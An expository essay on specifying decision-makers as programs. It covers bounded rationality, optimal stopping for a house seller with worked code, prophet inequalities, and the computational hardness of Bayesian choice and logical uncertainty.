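# Specifying a decision-maker as a program: information, criteria, search and finite computation

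## What a decision rule leaves for the programmer to decide

Decision theory is the study of how a person, a firm or a machine should choose when the results of each option are uncertain. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists work on it, and most start from one rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) credits the rule's formal version to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947. The rule is a standard for judging choices, but a computer needs a decision procedure, a step-by-step method that takes in information and returns a choice. The programmer has to decide a good deal before the rule becomes a procedure.

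Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Take a farmer who can sow wheat or barley. Wheat is worth 100 in a wet year and 60 in a dry one; barley is worth 80 either way. If the chance of a wet year is 60%, wheat has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, barley has 80, and the farmer who follows the rule sows wheat. As code, the rule comes out as a short loop:

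```
best_score = -infinity
for a in A:
    score = 0
    for s in S(a):
        score = score + P(s, a) * V(s)
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = a, score
return best
```

The loop is structured correctly, but it will not run because A (the acts), S (the outcomes each act may have), P (their probabilities) and V (their values) are undefined. The farmer example took all four as given. A real farmer could also rent the field out, leave it fallow or sow half of it with each crop, and the formula does not determine which of these acts to include in A.

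### Simon's list of ingredients

The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wrote down what models of rational choice generally need, in whole or in part:

1. the alternatives open to the chooser (everything the farmer could do with the field);
2. the alternatives the chooser considers, which may be fewer (wheat and barley);
3. the outcomes that could follow (a wet-year harvest, a dry-year harvest);
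4. a payoff function, which gives each outcome a value;
5. information about which outcomes may follow which alternative;
6. the probability of each outcome, given the alternative.

It is easy to overlook the difference between the alternatives available and those considered, because a textbook problem specifies all the available alternatives. Simon recounted giving students and friends a problem with a fixed set of options, in which the outcome was either a very large profit or ruin and nobody could compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the set and tried to invent options that depended less on the uncertain event. A program that loops over a fixed set A will never do this unless its author writes a step that adds to A.

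Even with a complete list, the program needs a criterion, a rule that determines which option counts as best or good enough. Simon set out three classical ones. Under the max-min rule, the chooser takes the act whose worst outcome is best. Under the probabilistic rule, the chooser takes the act with the highest expected utility. The certainty rule applies when each act has a single known outcome, and the chooser takes the act with the largest payoff. With the same field, payoffs and weather, the farmer sows wheat to maximise expected utility but barley under the max-min rule, because the worst payoff is 80 for barley and 60 for wheat.

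These rules require the chooser to put a payoff on every outcome and rank all the outcomes consistently, which leaves out consequences that nobody foresaw. The expected-utility rule also requires definite probabilities. Simon held that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than introspection suggests. His argument rests on missing evidence and concerns people. A programmer faces these requirements more directly, because each one is a table or a function that someone has to write.

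Simon also counted the chooser's own limits among the constraints of the problem. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, just as a fence does, and he thought limited computing capacity could restrict choice in the same way. The loop for the farmer includes no such limit, so nothing bounds how long it runs.

### Agent functions, agent programs and deadlines

Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a physical thing that receives percepts (a camera frame, a clock reading) and produces actions. Its *agent function*, f: Oᵗ → A, maps everything observed so far to an action, where Oᵗ is the set of possible histories of percepts up to time t. The function doesn't specify how to compute the action. One can picture it as a table with a row for every history, but the table would be far too large to store. An agent that receives one of two signals each second has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories after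 100 seconds, or about 10³⁰.

An *agent program* is code that produces an agent function by running on a particular machine, the *architecture*, which has its own speed and memory. In each time step, the architecture executes a limited number of the program's instructions, updates the program's internal state and outputs an action, which may be null if the program is still working. Null actions are part of the agent function, so a slow program and a fast one produce different agent functions even if they would eventually give the same answers. The same program may also produce different agent functions on different machines.

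For an architecture M, Russell and Subramanian define the set of feasible agent functions as those that some program for M produces:

Feasible(M) = { f | f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Feasibility is a much narrower notion than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, and feasible on a machine M if some program running on M returns the output at the right moment. For example, playing the best move in every position of a tournament chess game is computable, but doing so within the time limit is infeasible on an ordinary personal computer. A programmer can easily write code that searches every line of play to the end of the game and picks the best move against perfect opposition, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program's actual agent function is then a long string of null actions, during which it runs out of time and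 loses the game.

Even a short delay can ruin a choice. Russell and Subramanian also discuss a mail sorter that reads the address on each letter and sends it to a bin. If the machine has neither routed nor rejected a letter when the next one arrives, it jams, so rejecting a letter in time is better than reading its address perfectly but too late.

Perfect rationality is usually defined by the best of all agent functions, regardless of the machine, so the chosen function often lies outside Feasible(M). The feasible set may be vast, but it is finite. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, and can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. We can therefore look for the best of those programs, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

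### The best answer and the way to it

Simon addressed the same gap from economics. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour *substantively* rational when it is appropriate to the chooser's goals under the given conditions and constraints, and *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. To work out what is substantively rational, an economist needs to know the chooser's goals and environment, but not how the chooser thinks.

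His first illustration was the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest diet that supplies certain minimum amounts of protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within limits, given the price and composition of every food. There is one substantively rational answer. The procedural question is how to find it, which was hard in 1947. Dantzig (1990), the inventor of the simplex method for such problems, recalled that Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards tried the new method on a version with 9 equations and 77 unknowns. Nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 working days between them to solve it. The optimum was $39.69 a year, according to Dantzig's account in Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), and the economist George Stigler had already come within 24 cents of it by a shortcut. The work was worthwhile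 as a trial of a new method, but it would be absurd for one shopper to do 120 days of arithmetic to save 24 cents a year. The instruction "find the cheapest diet" doesn't specify how much calculation the answer is worth.

Simon's second illustration was the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of places. An optimum exists, and a program could find it by trying every tour. With 20 stops there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need roughly two years to try them all. With 25 stops it would need about ten million years. He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions.

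Complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, supplies terms for this. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) defines an algorithm as "a precisely specified list of instructions". A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip of under 500 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the legs of a proposed trip. It is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question on 3 December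 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, but Fortnow noted on the blog at the time that it does not improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ time for n stops.

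A problem's complexity class does not settle whether a programmer can solve it in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing programs work perfectly well on the cases people care about. The travelling salesman problem has proved more tractable than Simon expected. He wrote that computing the optimum was "infeasible for problems of any size and complexity" and would stay so for prospective computers. The University of Waterloo now reports a walking tour of 81,998 stops that is provably the shortest, after computations that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. According to the university's *Slice of Jeju*, four earlier tours of between 40,000 and 58,000 stops each took between 43 and 250 years of processor time. Simon was wrong about individual cases, but his distinction still holds.

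The rule "take the shortest route" leaves the programmer to decide when the program should return an answer, as a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden shows. Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long on 18 March 2003, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, less than a hundredth of one per cent. The proof that it was the shortest came on 20 May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. The rule is compatible with a program that returns the route in March 2003, one that returns it in June with the 69-unit bound on its error, and one that waits for the proof in May 2004.

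The programmer also decides how to model the problem, and may choose a payoff function partly because it is easy to compute. When Simon and colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's production level, they represented its costs by a quadratic function. They did not believe that real costs were quadratic, but the assumption simplified the calculation and reduced the data it needed to the expected values of future quantities. They judged that the resulting decisions would be good enough in the real factory.

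All this affects prediction as well as design. In one experiment that Simon describes, people earned a reward for each correct guess of the next symbol in a random sequence. There were two symbols, and one appeared 70% of the time. Guessing that symbol every time would have been right 70% of the time, but almost everyone looked for a pattern instead. They guessed each symbol about as often as it occurred and were right 58% of the time. An economist who knew only the goal and the environment would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Simon argued that to predict what people will do outside very simple situations, one has to know what information they have, how they represent it and which algorithms they can use.

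### "Can I write code yet?"

Mathematical notation can hide a missing ingredient. Software developers have an informal test for this, which is to ask "Can I write code yet?" Imagine a philosopher whose paper says that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest goodness, a quantity it calls G. The notation makes the proposal look formal. The philosopher then starts writing the program and completes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, using random numbers in place of G. When only the "move-goodness module" remains, the philosopher can't write it, because nobody has specified what G is.

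The programmer discovers this while the module is still blank, before any full run of the program. Working on the display only delayed the discovery. Someone who has learned what it is like to be unable to write a piece of code can make the same discovery sooner by trying to sketch G on a whiteboard.

Simon's 1955 paper contains a definition of a good move that would fill the gap. A position is worth +1 if White has a strategy that wins whatever Black does, 0 if White can force a draw but not a win, and −1 if Black can force a win. A good move is one that leads to a position of the highest value White can secure, and a programmer can turn this into a search through all possible continuations. The definition passes the test, but the program is useless in a tournament because no real computer would finish the search. Some researchers deliberately specify a program for unlimited computing power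 first, to understand the problem.

The philosopher's program does run with the random numbers in place, though, and it plays legal chess. An author who checked only whether the code runs would therefore have missed the problem.

### Three claims about programs

The half-built chess program helps distinguish three claims that people tend to confuse: that every running program settles the matters a decision rule leaves open, that writing the program makes its author notice them, and that the program represents them internally.

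The strongest of the three claims is that every running program fixes them, and it is close to true by definition. Once a program runs on a machine, it responds in some way to each history of percepts, even if the response is to do nothing. The philosopher's stopgap considers every legal move, uses no information about consequences, picks the move with the highest random number and stops after one pass through the list. The code settles all of this even though nobody proposed it as a theory of chess. However, the code indisputably settles only the program's behaviour, and two programs with different criteria can behave identically. If a program only looks up its responses in a table, "the options it considers" may be just a description that an observer finds convenient.

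People who write programs notice only some of the decisions they make. The blank module did force the philosopher to notice something. But whoever typed the comparison `score > best_score` in the farmer's loop very likely didn't know that it decides ties. If wheat and barley tie for the highest score, the program returns whichever comes first in the list. Simon described a similar case in a chess player who finds a forced mate and plays it without checking for others. Which mate the player chooses depends on the order in which the player examines moves, and Simon knew of no theory that predicted that order. Default settings and borrowed code give authors many more chances to decide things by accident.

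It is doubtful that every program represents these matters internally. Some programs do contain an explicit list of options and a function that scores them, as the farmer's loop would once someone had defined its terms. Russell and Subramanian, however, place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and an explicit copy of it within the agent is "by no means required". A designer might work out in advance how bad a jam is compared with a misrouted letter, use the figures to choose among sorting programs, and install one that contains neither figure. The machine would then handle the post as if it were weighing jams against errors.

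## A worked specification: selling a house under three sets of assumptions

The appendix to Simon's 1955 paper is about someone selling a house. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. If any offer that day exceeds it, the seller takes the highest one. Otherwise the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon worked out which acceptance prices give the highest expected sale price. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get by waiting, provided that the seller sets all later prices optimally.

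A seller with a list of acceptance prices only has to compare each day's offer with that day's price. Setting the prices is much harder, because the seller needs "virtually complete information" about how likely each offer is on every later day. Simon thought that a seller without this information would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in, without calculating probabilities.

A simpler version of the problem is small enough to program in full. Five buyers come one at a time, and each makes a single offer. The seller either accepts it, which ends the sale, or rejects it and loses that buyer for good. A seller who has rejected four offers must take the fifth. All three programs below choose between accepting and rejecting, but they differ in what the seller knows and in the criterion the seller uses.

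### Known distribution, highest expected price

Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100,000 and 400,000, independently of the others, and the seller wants the highest expected price. The thresholds come from *backward induction*, which means solving the last decision first.

The seller has to take the fifth offer, which averages 250,000, so the fourth is worth accepting if it is at least 250,000. Half of all offers are, and those average 325,000. A seller with two buyers left therefore expects 0.5 × 325,000 + 0.5 × 250,000 = 287,500, and this is the threshold for the third offer. The same step gives the earlier thresholds. If the seller expects v from the buyers still to come, then adding one more buyer in front of them raises the expectation to

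v′ = P(offer < v) × v + P(offer ≥ v) × (v + 400,000)/2

With v = 287,500, this is 0.625 × 287,500 + 0.375 × 343,750, or about 308,600, which is the threshold for the second offer. Repeating the step gives a threshold of about 322,500 for the first offer.

```
def expected_price_program(offers):
    thresholds = [322500, 308600, 287500, 250000, 0]
    for offer, threshold in zip(offers, thresholds):
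        if offer >= threshold:
            return offer
```

The program sells for about 332,500 on average. A seller who could see all five offers before choosing would average 350,000.

Problems of this kind belong to the theory of *optimal stopping*. *Knowing When to Stop* (2009) traces the theory to 1875, when the English mathematician Arthur Cayley found the best strategy for a buyer of lottery tickets. According to *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026), Cayley used backward induction and solved the case of four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4.

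The list of thresholds has five entries, so the code also assumes that the seller knows how many buyers will come. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) drops that assumption by having offers arrive at random times before a deadline, and the best acceptance price comes from a differential equation. The code also gives the seller no influence over the buyers. *The Home Selling Problem* estimates a model on the sales of 780 English properties in which the owner also chooses a list price and can change it every week, and a higher list price brings fewer buyers.

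### Ranks only, best chance of the top offer

Now suppose that the seller can tell which offer so far is the highest but knows nothing about the offers still to come. The seller wants the best chance of accepting the highest of the five offers, and every order of the offers is equally likely. This is called the *secretary problem*, after a version about an employer interviewing candidates. The best program skips the first two offers and then accepts the next one that is higher than all those before it.

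```
def rank_program(offers):
    best_skipped = max(offers[:2])
    for offer in offers[2:]:
        if offer > best_skipped:
            return offer
    return offers[-1]
```

The top offer is equally likely to come in any of the five places. If it comes first or second, the program misses it. If it comes third, the program always takes it. If it comes fourth, the program takes it unless it has already stopped at the third, so the best of the first three must be among the two it skipped, which has a chance of 2/3. If the top offer comes last, the best of the first four must be among the two skipped, which has a chance of 1/2. The chance of success is therefore

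1/5 × (1 + 2/3 + 1/2) = 13/30, or about 43%.

Skipping one offer would give 5/12 (42%) and skipping three would give 7/20 (35%). For a long list of n offers, the seller should skip about n/e of them, where e ≈ 2.718, which gives a chance of success of about 1/e, or 37%.

### Bounds only, best worst-case share

The third seller knows only that every offer will be between 100,000 and 400,000. The offers may follow any pattern within those bounds, and the seller wants to guarantee the largest possible fraction of the best offer.

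A program with a single threshold t can go wrong in two ways. It may accept an offer of t just before someone offers 400,000, which leaves the seller with t/400,000 of the best offer. Or it may reject an offer just under t and end up with 100,000, which is about 100,000/t of the best offer. Raising t increases the first share but reduces the second. The two are equal when t is the square root of 100,000 × 400,000, or 200,000, where both are one half.

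```
def bounds_program(offers):
    for offer in offers:
        if offer >= 200000:
            return offer
    return offers[-1]
```

No program that decides without randomness can guarantee the seller more than half of the best offer. Suppose the first offer is 200,000. If the program accepts it, the next buyer may offer 400,000, and if the program rejects it, the other four buyers may all offer 100,000. The seller gets half of the best offer either way. The computer scientist Ran El-Yaniv and colleagues analysed this rule for traders who know only the highest and lowest prices a market can reach.

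### One run of the three programs

Suppose the offers are 210,000, 330,000, 260,000, 390,000 and 300,000, in that order. The expected-price program rejects the first, which is below 322,500, and accepts 330,000. The rank program skips the first two, rejects 260,000 and accepts 390,000. The bounds program accepts 210,000 immediately.

The rank program earns the most here, but this depends on the order of the offers. If the same five offers arrive in the order 390,000, 210,000, 330,000, 260,000, 300,000, the other two programs sell at once for 390,000, while the rank program skips that offer, receives no higher one and sells for the last offer, 300,000. If the market is falling and the offers are 310,000, 290,000, 250,000, 200,000 and 120,000, the bounds program gets 310,000 and the other two get 120,000.

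A fairer comparison includes every sequence of offers that could occur. In the table below, the middle two columns assume uniform offers, and the last allows any sequence within the bounds.

| Program | Price in the first run | Average price | Chance of the top offer | Worst-case share of the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-price | 330,000 | 332,500 | 61% | 31% |
| Rank | 390,000 | 290,000 | 43% | 25% |
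| Bounds | 210,000 | 299,400 | 34% | 50% |

The program that won the run does not come first in any other column. The expected-price program has a 61% chance of accepting the top offer, against 43% for the rank program, even though the rank program is designed to get that offer. The expected-price program does better because it uses the distribution of offers, but its 61% depends on the offers really being uniformly distributed. If the market has weakened and nobody offers as much as 250,000, it rejects the first four buyers, and its chance of accepting the top offer falls to 20%. The rank program's chance stays at 43%, since it only requires the offers to come in random order.

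### What knowing the distribution is worth

These programs differ in both information and criterion, so comparing them does not isolate the value of the information. Research on *prophet inequalities* isolates it by holding the criterion fixed. It compares the seller with an imaginary prophet who sees every offer in advance and takes the best. The measure is the ratio of the seller's expected price to the prophet's. A rule's guarantee is the lowest value of this ratio over all the distributions of offers that its assumptions allow.

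With five uniform offers the ratio is 332,500/350,000, or 95%, but it can be lower for other distributions. If the offers are independent draws from one distribution and the seller knows it, the best ratio the seller can guarantee is about 0.745. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) proved in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that this guarantee falls to 1/e, about 0.368, if the seller does not know the distribution.

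The secretary rule guarantees the seller at least 1/e of the top offer on average, because it picks that offer with probability at least 1/e whatever the amounts are. This bound excludes any money earned by selling at a lower offer, such as the second-best. Even so, Correa and colleagues showed that, for large numbers of offers, no rule can guarantee a larger fraction.

Their proof is easiest to follow with two offers. A rule is then a function p(x), the probability of accepting a first offer of x. Because there are infinitely many possible amounts, p must be almost constant on some infinite set of them. If all the offers come from that set, the rule effectively ignores the amounts. Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that any large enough structure must contain, extends this to n offers. The researchers then built a distribution from such amounts. Each buyer offers one of them, a prize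 at least n³ times larger than any other, with probability 1/n². Nearly all of the prophet's expected gain comes from this prize. The seller has to recognize it from ranks alone, so the limit of the secretary problem applies.

With 20 buyers, the prize would be at least 8,000 times larger than any other offer, which is unrealistic for a house. If the seller knows that offers lie between 100,000 and 400,000, the bounds program guarantees at least half of the highest offer for every sequence. The 0.368 figure applies to a seller who does not know the bounds.

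### Learning from past offers

Most sellers are in between, with some records of earlier offers. Correa and colleagues found that the guarantee stays at 1/e if the number of past offers becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. With n − 1 past offers, it rises to at least 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. For five buyers, the seller starts with four past offers and accepts the first new offer only if it beats all four. After a rejection, the seller adds the new offer to the four, discards one of the five at random and uses the highest of the remaining four as the next threshold. Each buyer the seller reaches has a one-in-five chance of beating the threshold, and an offer that beats it is worth, on average, as much as the best of five. The guarantee is therefore the chance of selling, 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67.

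Later papers filled in the range between 0.368 and 0.745:

- **Fewer past offers than buyers.** With βn past offers, where β is at most about 0.58, the best guarantee is exactly (1 + β)/e, according to Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2020), in *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets*. Half as many past offers as buyers gives 0.55.
- **As many past offers as buyers.** Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping*, raised the guarantee to 0.671. The 2018 paper had shown that it cannot exceed 0.693.
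- **Many more past offers than buyers.** The same 2023 paper gives a guarantee of at least 0.737 with 99 past offers for every buyer to come.

The method in the 2018 paper needed on the order of n² past offers to get close to 0.745. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg, 2019) reduced this to a fixed multiple of n by using less precise estimates. The best rule for a known distribution sets each threshold so that a buyer's offer exceeds it with a certain probability. The earlier method estimated each probability to within 1/n, which takes many past offers when the probability is near one half. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an error of a small percentage of the probability itself does little harm.

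*Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) considers a seller who knows only how many offers to expect and the average value of the best one. Starting the threshold at that value and lowering it steadily to zero guarantees, on average, at least 0.6906 of that value. Lowering it slowly at first and faster later guarantees 0.7419, close to the 0.7454 for a seller who knows the whole distribution. These guarantees describe worst cases, so a seller facing a more favourable distribution may still gain from knowing all of it. Estimating the average best offer well also takes a fair number of past offers.

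All these results assume that the buyers are alike. If each buyer's offer has its own known distribution and the order is fixed, the best guarantee is only one half. Suppose the first buyer will certainly offer 100,000, and the second will offer 10 million with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The seller expects 100,000 from either, while the prophet averages 199,000. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that one past offer from each buyer's distribution is enough to guarantee one half, the same guarantee as with the full distributions. The seller uses the highest of those past offers as a threshold and accepts the first new offer above it.

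### Several possible markets

A seller may also know what a good market and a bad market look like without knowing which one this is. The 2020 paper showed that if the list of possible markets can be any finite length, this knowledge doesn't raise the guarantee above 1/e, even when the seller also knows the probability of each market. Fischer and Schewior (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities for Mixtures of I.I.D. Random Variables*, found that with k possible markets, the best guarantee exceeds 1/e by roughly 1/k^(2/3), so making the list eight times as long cuts the advantage to about a quarter.

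In this situation a rejected offer is also evidence about the offers to come. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three buyers, adapted here with round numbers. In an ordinary market, each buyer offers 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. In a boom, which has probability one in 10,000, each buyer offers a million with probability 1% and otherwise 100. An offer of nothing proves that the market is ordinary, so the seller should then accept the next 100. A seller who has seen only offers of 100 should hold out for the million until the last buyer. This rule earns about 5 on average, while the best rule that ignores earlier offers earns about 4. In other examples the gap can be arbitrarily large.

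The program for a known distribution needed only a list of five thresholds. When the market is uncertain, the right threshold depends on the offers already rejected. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of buyers, so backward induction over all of them soon becomes impractical. For buyers who are alike, AmaniHamedani and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm whose expected price comes within any chosen percentage of the best rule's.

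## Stating what the agent knows

The house seller in the uniform market knew how many buyers would come and how likely each offer was. The thresholds follow from those facts, but the seller could not use the thresholds before working them out by backward induction. So "what the agent knows" can mean the data the agent holds or everything that follows from the data. With five buyers, the difference is a few minutes of arithmetic. In other problems, the calculation takes more effort than the decision is worth, or no computer could finish it. In those problems, a model's predictions depend on which meaning its author intended.

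### A bet on a digit of π

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard example in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), in which a person has to risk money on a remote digit of π. In Savage's theory of choice, people maximise expected utility using probabilities that express their own beliefs, and they act on all the logical consequences of what they know. The definition of π determines every digit, so the bettor has to compute the digit before betting, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. He suspected that it could not, but was unable to prove it.

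*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The laws of probability already contain this assumption. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit might reasonably pay up to 10 cents for the ticket, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why the laws of probability allow only a price of $1 or zero. Whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the bettor must be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2 and value the ticket at $1. If the digit is not a 7, the bettor must be equally sure of that, and the ticket must be worth nothing.

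The bettor's doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from the agent's information but that the agent has not yet computed. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with empirical uncertainty by imagining a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and thinking longer won't help. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd and we haven't worked that out, in which case we can find the answer without observing anything new.

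### Knowing how a signal arises

The problem posed by a remote digit of π also arises in ordinary models of learning from evidence. The seller who did not know whether the market was ordinary or booming had a table with the probability of each offer in each kind of market. With such a *likelihood table*, applying Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) takes a few multiplications. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent has this table. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's condition, its records, its managers' reporting choices and its auditors' procedures together produce the published accounts, but still have no idea how likely a failing firm would have been to publish exactly these accounts.

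In Liu's model there is a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a prior probability for each state and a positive payoff u(a, θ) for each action a in each state θ. All of these are fixed. What varies is the *sampler* q, a circuit that takes the state and a string R of random bits and outputs a signal s. The agent receives a complete description of the circuit together with one signal, and returns an action. Liu calls a rule for doing this a *selector*. The best action is the one with the highest value of

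W(a) = Σ prior(θ) × q(s | θ) × u(a, θ), summed over the states θ,

where q(s | θ) is the fraction of random strings for which the circuit outputs s in state θ. Running the circuit once is cheap. Finding that fraction may mean counting over all the strings, and 100 random bits already give about 10³⁰ of them. The agent therefore holds all the data that determine the likelihoods but may never have the likelihoods themselves.

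Liu proved that, if P ≠ PP, a polynomial-time selector can make the exact Bayesian choice for every circuit and every signal only when some action is best in every state. For example, if wheat earned more than barley in both wet and dry years, a farmer could sow wheat without reading the weather forecast. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by determining whether more than half of a polynomial-time program's random runs answer "yes". It includes all of NP, so P ≠ PP is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP.

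The proof is easiest to follow in a small case that Liu also uses, presented here as an investor's decision. A firm is sound or failing, with equal probability, and the investor buys or sells. Buying a sound firm or selling a failing one pays 1, and the wrong choice pays 0.5. MAJSAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables is true for more than half of the 2ⁿ ways of filling them in. It is as hard as any problem in PP.

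Build a circuit that fills in the variables at random and then shows a green or a red light. If the formula comes out true, the light is green with probability 3/4 for a sound firm and 1/4 for a failing one. If it comes out false, these two probabilities change places. Let z be the fraction of fillings that make the formula true. A sound firm then shows green with probability

3/4 × z + 1/4 × (1 − z) = 1/4 + z/2,

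and a failing firm does so with probability 3/4 − z/2. The two add up to 1 and the states were equally likely, so after a green light the firm is sound with probability 1/4 + z/2. That is more than one half exactly when z is. An investor who always makes the best choice will therefore buy on green if most fillings make the formula true and sell if most make it false, and in doing so solves MAJSAT. (Liu adjusts the circuit slightly so that exact ties cannot occur.) The general proof does the same thing with any two nearby beliefs that call for different actions.

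The circuit has only two signals and a short description, but the choice is hard because z may differ from one half by as little as one part in 2ⁿ.

### Settling for less than the best

When z is that close to one half, buying and selling are worth almost the same, so a mistake costs the investor almost nothing. It may therefore seem enough to require a nearly optimal choice. Liu considered selectors that guarantee at least a fraction c of the best expected payoff after every signal.

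Some guarantees come free. An investor who always buys gets 1 or 0.5, when the best payoff is 1 in either state, and so is sure of at least half. For any set of payoffs, the best guarantee from a single fixed action is

γ = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over states θ of u(a, θ) / M(θ),

where M(θ) is the highest payoff available in state θ. For the investor, both actions have a minimum of 0.5, so γ = 0.5. Liu proved that if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time selector can guarantee any fraction above γ. A guarantee of 51% is intractable, just as a guarantee of 99% is.

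Suppose that someone did have a fast selector with a 51% guarantee. It would solve SAT, the NP-complete problem of whether any filling at all makes a formula true:

1. Set the formula's first variable to true, which leaves a shorter formula T, and to false, which leaves another, F.
2. Build a circuit that fills in the remaining variables at random. For a sound firm, it shows green when T comes out true. For a failing firm, it shows green when F comes out true.
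3. Ask the selector what to do on green. Suppose it buys. If F could be made true and T could not, only a failing firm could ever show green, and buying would earn 0.5 out of a possible 1, which breaks the guarantee. So if either formula can be made true, T can, and it is safe to discard F. If the selector sells, discard T.
4. Repeat with the next variable. After n calls, only one complete filling is left. If it makes the original formula true, the answer is "yes". If it doesn't, no filling does.

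Tossing a coin helps a little, because an investor who buys or sells at random expects 0.75 whichever state holds. A selector judged by its expected payoff can therefore guarantee 75% without looking at the signal. Liu found the same barrier above that level, assuming that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve SAT either.

### What sampling recovers

In the SAT construction, the green light may come on only once in 2ⁿ runs. An investor who misreads it does badly on that run but loses almost nothing on average, which suggests judging a selector by its average payoff over all signals. An investor who always knew the state would average 1, and one who ignores the signal averages 0.75, so an investor can get 75% of the best average without using the signal.

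Guaranteeing more than 75% for every circuit is still intractable, but this result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The assumption is, in effect, that no fast randomised algorithm can always tell whether two circuits produce nearly the same outputs or very different ones. Several cryptographic systems rely on problems of this kind being hard. In the proof, a sound firm's signals come from one circuit and a failing firm's from the other. If the circuits' outputs are very different, signals nearly reveal the state, so a selector with the guarantee must earn clearly more than 0.75. No selector can earn that much if the outputs are nearly the same. Running the selector repeatedly and averaging its payoffs would therefore tell the two cases apart. This construction needs an exponentially large number of possible signals.

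When there are few possible signals, the agent can make its own table. It runs the circuit N times in each state, counts how often each signal comes up, and treats the frequencies as likelihoods. With K possible signals, Liu's bound for the investor says that the agent gets at least a fraction c of the best average payoff, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ 1.78 / (1 − c)² × (0.69 K + ln(2/δ)).

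To reach 90% of the best average with 95% confidence, an agent needs about 1,900 runs in each state if there are ten possible signals, and about 130 billion if the signal can be any string of 30 bits. Liu also proved that, for guarantees close to 100%, an agent learning only from a fixed set of runs cannot reduce the number needed by more than a constant factor.

Sampling can always fail because of an unlucky draw, so the result comes with a confidence level. Liu expects that a deterministic selector could achieve the average guarantee when signals are few, but this remains an open question.

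These worst-case results show that no single fast method works for every circuit, but they don't rule out fast methods that exploit the structure of a particular audit or drug trial. Stating that "the agent knows how the signal is generated" is an incomplete specification, because the agent's problem is easy with a likelihood table but may be intractable with only the circuit. Liu suggests that, in the worst case, reading the circuit's description may be no more useful than being able to run it.

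### Coherence with unfinished reasoning

An agent that cannot finish a calculation still has to act, so it needs a probability for the answer. Savage's contemporaries tested whether a set of probabilities makes sense by asking whether the agent would accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An agent whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept one. But this test is too strict for logical facts. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out that the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. If the digit of π is a 3, then selling someone the ticket on 7 for 10 cents is a Dutch book, because the ticket loses in every consistent world.

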